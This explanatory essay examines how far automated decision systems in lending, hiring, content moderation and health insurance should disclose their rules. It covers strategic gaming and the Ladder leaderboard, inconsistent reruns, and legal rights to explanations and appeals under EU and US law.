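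The participants were trying to win a prize, not a loan, so a real lender could lose more or less than this. Some borrowers also use tactics that don't require knowing the scoring rule. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, reports that borrowers have coped with their debts by changing SIM cards, which lenders use to identify them, or by borrowing elsewhere to repay.

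Openness can even benefit the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer that uses two features to find talented workers. One, such as training, makes people more productive and takes talented people less effort. The other is more common among talented people, but anyone can copy it with almost no effort. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know what the second feature is, so talented people benefit from it without trying and train less. Once the rule is public, everyone copies the second feature, so it stops being informative and talented applicants have to train more to stand out.

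The employer can gain from openness in two ways. Either only the talented applicants find the extra training worthwhile, which makes them easy to identify, or everyone trains more and the average recruit becomes more productive. The employer may gain more from openness when the secret feature was a very good predictor, because talented applicants then had the least reason to train. But in most cases where the employer gains, applicants lose, because they bear the burden of the extra training. An institution's preference for openness therefore does not prove that openness helps applicants.

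Cofone and Strandburg argue that institutions shouldn't be free to decide for themselves what to disclose, because decision-makers act on the public's behalf but have interests of their own. For example, an agency whose workload grows with each person it accepts has a reason not to explain how to qualify.

### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can also describe its rule truthfully but incompletely. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies systems that announce several possible rules, including the real one, without giving the odds of each. For example, an employer might announce that a coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. The paper assumes that applicants are cautious and prepare only if doing so guarantees success under every announced rule.

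Suppose 300 people apply for a job: 100 know both problem-solving and algorithms, 50 know only problem-solving, 50 only algorithms, and 100 neither. The employer wants anyone who knows at least one topic, and privately plans to ask about problem-solving. Each applicant gains 5 from getting the job and loses 3 from the effort of cramming a topic well enough to pass.

| What the employer announces | Who passes | Wrong decisions |
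|---|---|---|
| The interview covers problem-solving | All 300, because everyone who needs to can cram it | 100 |
| Nothing | The 150 who already know problem-solving | 50 |
| The interview covers one of the two topics | The 200 who know at least one | 0 |

In the last case, people who know neither topic would have to spend 6 on a job worth 5, so they don't prepare. People who know one topic cram the other and pass. Partial disclosure works better here than full disclosure or none, as it can in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model.

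Some of this accuracy requires extra effort from qualified people, such as the 50 applicants who know only problem-solving and cram algorithms needlessly. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, for a given rule, adding more possible rules to the announcement can never reduce the effort qualified people need to be sure of passing. They therefore propose that a regulator limit how vague an institution can be. Vagueness about the threshold alone had only a limited effect in their analysis.

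The method also assumes that applicants are cautious. A bolder applicant who knows neither topic might cram one and hope the employer chose it. Repeat applications weaken the method further, because anyone who has sat the interview knows which topic the employer chose and can reapply or tell others. The employer would have to choose again for each round of applicants.

### What auditors and the public need

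Giving different audiences different information avoids much of the conflict between openness and gaming. Cofone and Strandburg would have institutions start by publishing two things that people can't use to game a decision. One is how outcomes are distributed across social groups. The other is an error profile, which gives the rates at which the system wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses people, overall and for each group. These rates can be hard to estimate because, for example, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The institution should therefore also publish how it estimated them. Cofone and Strandburg treat a missing error profile as a warning sign, because it means the institution is making important decisions without knowing how often they are wrong.

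If the profile shows large unexplained differences between groups, they would require more disclosure in stages. The institution could first publish where its data came from, what the system tries to predict and how it was tested. It could then show the weights and code to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court, which can order the parties to keep them confidential. These intermediaries need scrutiny too because, for instance, an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

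Hall and colleagues note that most people don't understand encryption, but benefit because experts can examine it. When security researchers find a weakness that would be dangerous to publish immediately, they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. Someone who discovers that a certain phrase gets complaints paid could do the same. This depends on institutions accepting such reports, but Hall and colleagues describe companies that responded with legal threats or attacks on the researcher's reputation.

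### The Ladder

Repeated attempts make it harder to decide what a system should reveal, because people can use each response to plan the next submission. Machine learning competitions have the same problem. Teams predict a set of hidden answers, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. A team can climb the leaderboard without improving its method by submitting many random variations and keeping the changes that happen to score well. In 2015 Kaggle, which runs many such competitions, dealt with this mainly by limiting how often teams could submit.

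*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a team its new score only if it beats the team's best reported score by more than a set margin. The leaderboard rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the team sees its best reported score again. The table shows a run with a margin of one percentage point.

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Accuracy it must exceed | Reported accuracy |
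|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | None | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 71% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.2% | 72% | 72% |

An ordinary leaderboard would show the team that its second version scored slightly higher than the first and its third scored lower. Those differences could be luck, and a team that used them to guide its changes would be fitting its method to the test. The Ladder shows 70% all three times, so the team can't act on them.

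Blum and Hardt prove that this works even if teams can submit as often as they like. When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, their upper limit on the Ladder's error grows by only about 26%, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold. They tested the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and its ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. The simple version assumes each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

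The Ladder would serve refused applicants badly. With a margin of five points, the applicant who scored 20 with the invented lender could pay off $2,000 of debt, reach 24 and still see 20. She might conclude that paying off debt doesn't help. If she then borrowed another $5,000, she would still see 20, even though her position was much worse. The Ladder also can't hide the decision itself, and yes-or-no answers are enough to find a threshold.

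The Ladder makes more sense for tools that give feedback on drafts. An author testing 20 abstracts on an AI reviewer would see a new score only after a clear improvement, so she would spend less time chasing random variation. But the Ladder filters out small differences and lets large ones through, whatever their cause. If exaggerating a paper's contribution reliably adds a point to the score, the exaggerated abstract will exceed the margin just as a real improvement would.

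### Whether better reasons reduce retrying

Giving good reasons for a rejection can prevent attempts that fail because the applicant didn't know what was wrong. The family that broke two public housing rules needs three applications to succeed if it hears about one obstacle at a time, but only two if it hears about both at once. Better reasons may not reduce the total number of submissions, though, because some people who would have given up may apply again once they know how to succeed.

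The form of the reasons also matters. Participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study misjudged the weights they were shown, so an applicant would probably find "Pay off $5,000" more useful than being told that debt counts twice as much as income.

Giving people only the reasons for a rejection doesn't discourage them from resubmitting the same application in the hope of a different result. Suppose the lender with the varying score tells the applicants with scores of 20 and 28 that their debts are too high. This is true of both, but only the second could pass on a rerun. If the lender also tells them how far they fell short and how much its scores vary, the first will learn that a rerun is pointless, but the second will learn that it might work.

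### Telling people that a rerun might differ

If an institution keeps quiet about this variation to avoid many reruns, people who already know about it, such as brokers, frequent applicants and readers of online forums, can still resubmit. Everyone else may mistake a chance refusal for a firm judgement and give up a good claim. Hall and colleagues argue that developers should state what their systems don't guarantee as clearly as what they do guarantee. Publishing a flip rate does this by showing that the system won't always give the same decision on the same application.

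An individual learns very little from an average flip rate, however. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, of which 940 would get the same answer every time and 60 have an equal chance of either answer on each run. Two runs would give different answers in 3% of cases on average. An applicant who hears "3%" can't tell whether a second run of her case would certainly give the same answer or has an even chance of giving a different one.

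An institution can check whether its system decides an applicant's case consistently by running the case several times before it replies. If every run ends in refusal, it can tell her so, and she will know that another rerun is unlikely to help. She still needs reasons and a way to appeal, because some systems repeat their errors and the refusal could be wrong. If the runs give different results, the institution can tell her that the system couldn't decide her case reliably and that a person will review it. She then has little reason to rerun the case herself. An institution that instead stores its first answer should tell applicants that it does. Otherwise, someone who resubmits and gets the same refusal may think that a new assessment confirmed it.

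Auditors need flip rates for each group and for cases near the threshold, since a system can be equally accurate for two groups while giving one of them less consistent answers. The public needs an overall flip rate and an explanation of how the institution measured it, because different methods give different rates for the same system.

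## What the law requires systems to explain and reconsider

Institutions can mostly choose whether to publish a flip rate, but the law often requires them to explain individual refusals and sometimes to reconsider them.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the institution must explain | What it must reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | How it used the person's data to reach the result | Usually the decision, with a person involved, if the applicant contests it |
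| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Removal of posts and similar restrictions | The facts, the rule applied and any use of automation | The decision, if the user complains to the platform in time |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons | Nothing |

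### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with its own safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A lender would not meet this duty by rerunning its model five times and following the majority.

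Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

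An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, her value on each factor and a list of other scores from the same period, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, but that a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy that right, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

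That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could perhaps comply by telling the applicant that she would have passed with $5,000 less debt. But the judgment does not require the lender to name the smallest change that would have let her pass, or a change she could make.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore never see the formula. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

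Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person made using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

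It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published that July postponed several sections for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so on a plain reading it already applies. But those sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. A court may have to settle the point.

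The GDPR may change too. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a European Commission proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An early compromise among national governments apparently dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing text remains in force for now.

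The Digital Services Act separately requires social media platforms that remove a post to tell the user which facts and which rule they relied on and whether they used automation. All but the smallest platforms must then accept complaints for at least six months, and they can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. The charity whose breast-screening advertisement a filter mistook for pornography can therefore insist on human involvement in its complaint. Platforms don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, so spammers don't get feedback they could use to adjust their next attempt.

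### What American institutions must tell people

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a US lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

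Lenders can still give reasons with little detail. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Under the approach suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the applicant would also learn how much each fact mattered.

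California has added rules for businesses that use automated systems, without real human involvement, to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using the system, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and in many cases let people opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It can also withhold trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud or security breaches. The rules nominally cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy act, so refused borrowers will often have to rely on the federal rules.

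Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed its start to June 2026 and repeatedly reopened debate over its content. The original text therefore shows the law's approach more reliably than businesses' current duties. It entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal with human review. A business could withhold trade secrets, but it had to tell the person it was doing so and on what basis. Businesses also remained free to act against fraud and security threats.

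### When a repeated request becomes abuse

These laws neither give a refused borrower the right to resubmit the same application nor forbid it. A private lender can usually set its own waiting period for reapplying. The legal limits on repetition mostly apply to complaints and requests for information.

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly because it is repetitive. The organisation has to prove this. A parallel rule covers complaints to data protection authorities, and the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how to apply it in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025). A man had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in about 20 months, each against a different organisation, and regularly telephoned to add to them. The authority refused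 to deal with another complaint from him.

The Court of Justice held that the number of complaints alone can't make them excessive. If many companies ignore someone's requests, that person may need to complain many times, so a fixed limit could punish them for the companies' failures. The authority must show an abusive intention, such as a plan to paralyse it with complaints about organisations the person has no connection with. It can't use a lack of staff as an excuse, because governments must fund authorities to handle the complaints they receive. If it proves abuse, it can charge a fee or refuse the complaint, but it must give reasons for its choice.

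A year later, the Court ruled that even a first request can be abusive. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and then asked to see the data it held on him. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely did this to many companies and then demanded compensation. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), he made the request 13 days after subscribing and claimed at least €1,000. The Court left the outcome to the German court, but held that a company may refuse a request if it proves that the person made it only to create grounds for a claim. His history with other companies can count as evidence.

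The Court's test is about purpose, so a single request can be abusive even though seventy-seven complaints can be legitimate. This fits the earlier finding that the number of attempts is weak evidence of gaming. If a refused borrower asks for an explanation so that she can reapply, her request is probably not abusive, because she wants to understand how the lender used her data and the advantage she seeks is a loan, not a payment under the GDPR. If she applies five times and is refused each time, she also has five decisions to ask about. A broker who probes with invented customers is in a weaker position, since the GDPR protects data about real people.

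The number of complaints matters more under the Digital Services Act. Article 23 requires a platform to suspend its handling of complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, for a reasonable time and after a warning. The platform must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, the person's intention. Ten unfounded complaints out of 12 look much worse than ten out of 200. The same article requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, which could stop the seller of the fake cancer cure even if each version of the advertisement is different.

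Under American credit reporting law, a company that supplies data to a credit bureau must investigate when a consumer disputes the data directly, but it can treat the dispute as frivolous if it has already investigated one that is substantially the same. This is a legal version of the new-facts test and has the same weakness, because a consumer whose complete evidence was misread may have nothing new to add.

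### Whether anyone is entitled to the same answer twice

None of the laws above guarantees that two runs on the same file will agree. The closest EU case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice required the company to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it had given CK. That duty is only to explain a difference, and it arose from two conflicting accounts of one person's credit, not from a rerun. Discrimination law doesn't guarantee agreement either, because it covers differences linked to characteristics such as race or sex. Rounding errors have no such link unless a system is less consistent for one group.

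US federal agencies face a stricter standard than private lenders. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an agency that changes its policy without explanation can lose on that ground. But courts often review individual findings of fact more loosely, asking only whether substantial evidence supports them. In *Consolo v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1966), the Supreme Court accepted that the same evidence can support two inconsistent conclusions, so in a close case a court might uphold either a refusal or an acceptance.

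Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that AI strains this system. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important part of the problem. An agency that follows a model's recommendation can't be sure which factors the model used, and the model's explanation may not reflect them. Salem gives the example of an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

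Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check that the agency followed a proper procedure. Salem thinks this would work less well for AI. Using AI is optional for agencies, unlike using people, and protections such as oaths of office and whistleblower laws have no equivalent for a model.

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that agencies using machine learning to write general rules could probably satisfy the courts by documenting how they designed, trained and tested the model. It warns that this may still fall short of the Act's aims of transparency and accountability. Its reasoning doesn't transfer directly to individual benefit decisions, but such documentation could include a flip rate among the test results.

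A claimant who received two different answers on the same file would have useful evidence. If the agency blamed its refusal on a missing medical record, and the same model approved the same file the next day, the missing record alone could not explain the refusal. She would still need a court to treat the inconsistency as a legal fault and not just a sign of a close case.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government system be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, with the same inputs giving the same outputs, so that the person can examine how it was made. To follow this advice, which is not legally binding, an agency would need to keep records of each version of its system.

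The law sometimes allows an earlier decision to block a later application. If someone's claim for US Social Security disability benefits ends in a final refusal and she applies again on the same facts and issues, a judge can dismiss her request for a hearing. This works like the stored answers described earlier, so the chance to appeal before the decision becomes final is very important.

### Health insurance denials

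Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the case of Carol Clemens, a Medicare Advantage patient who entered a nursing facility for rehabilitation after a life-threatening collapse. Ten days later, her insurer refused to pay for a longer stay, although she couldn't walk without help or eat solid food and her doctor had prescribed about three more weeks. She appealed, and the insurer refused again a day later, stating that the stay was "not medically necessary". She went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. Clemens is one of several people suing UnitedHealth Group, alleging that it used AI in place of doctors' judgement. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, not a court's findings.

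The stated reason would have helped her very little, because "medically necessary" is the general standard for coverage. Ziegler notes that neither Congress nor the health department has given it a binding definition. Some experts defend the vagueness because good care depends on the individual patient. But a patient who is told only that her care didn't meet the standard can't tell whether the insurer misread her file, lacked a document or disagreed with her doctor. Credit law forbids a similar practice, in which a lender tells an applicant only that she failed its internal criteria. Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to state specific reasons, and Ziegler argues for more specific letters, more published data and more help with appeals.

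Few patients appeal, but most appeals succeed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. That is about 306,000 reversals, or just under one for every ten denials.

The figures don't show that 82% of all denials were wrong. People with strong cases or determined doctors are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because they include a document that the first request lacked. The table shows how much the overall share of wrong denials depends on the 2.8 million that nobody appealed. The data also don't separate denials that involved AI from others.

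| Share of unappealed denials that an appeal would have reversed | Extra reversals | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 565,000 | 27% |
| 40% | 1.1 million | 45% |
| 81.7% (same as for actual appeals) | 2.3 million | 82% |

Even in the second row, more wrongful denials would go uncorrected than corrected. An insurer could narrow the range by having doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials, but it has little financial reason to, because it keeps the money when nobody challenges a wrongful denial. Appeal success rates also vary by type of insurance. For plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

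For a patient with a plausible case, trying again is often a sensible way to correct an error. Her doctor could submit a new request with fuller notes, which may be quick, but the request can go back through the process that refused the first one. If she instead appeals a Medicare Advantage denial over medical necessity, a doctor who wasn't involved in the first decision must review the case, and if the insurer still refuses, it must send the file to an independent reviewer. Either route helps other patients only if someone notices a pattern. Landau and colleagues recommend that government agencies monitor how often people challenge their systems' decisions, because frequent challenges can indicate a faulty system. That signal would be weak in Medicare Advantage because nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged.
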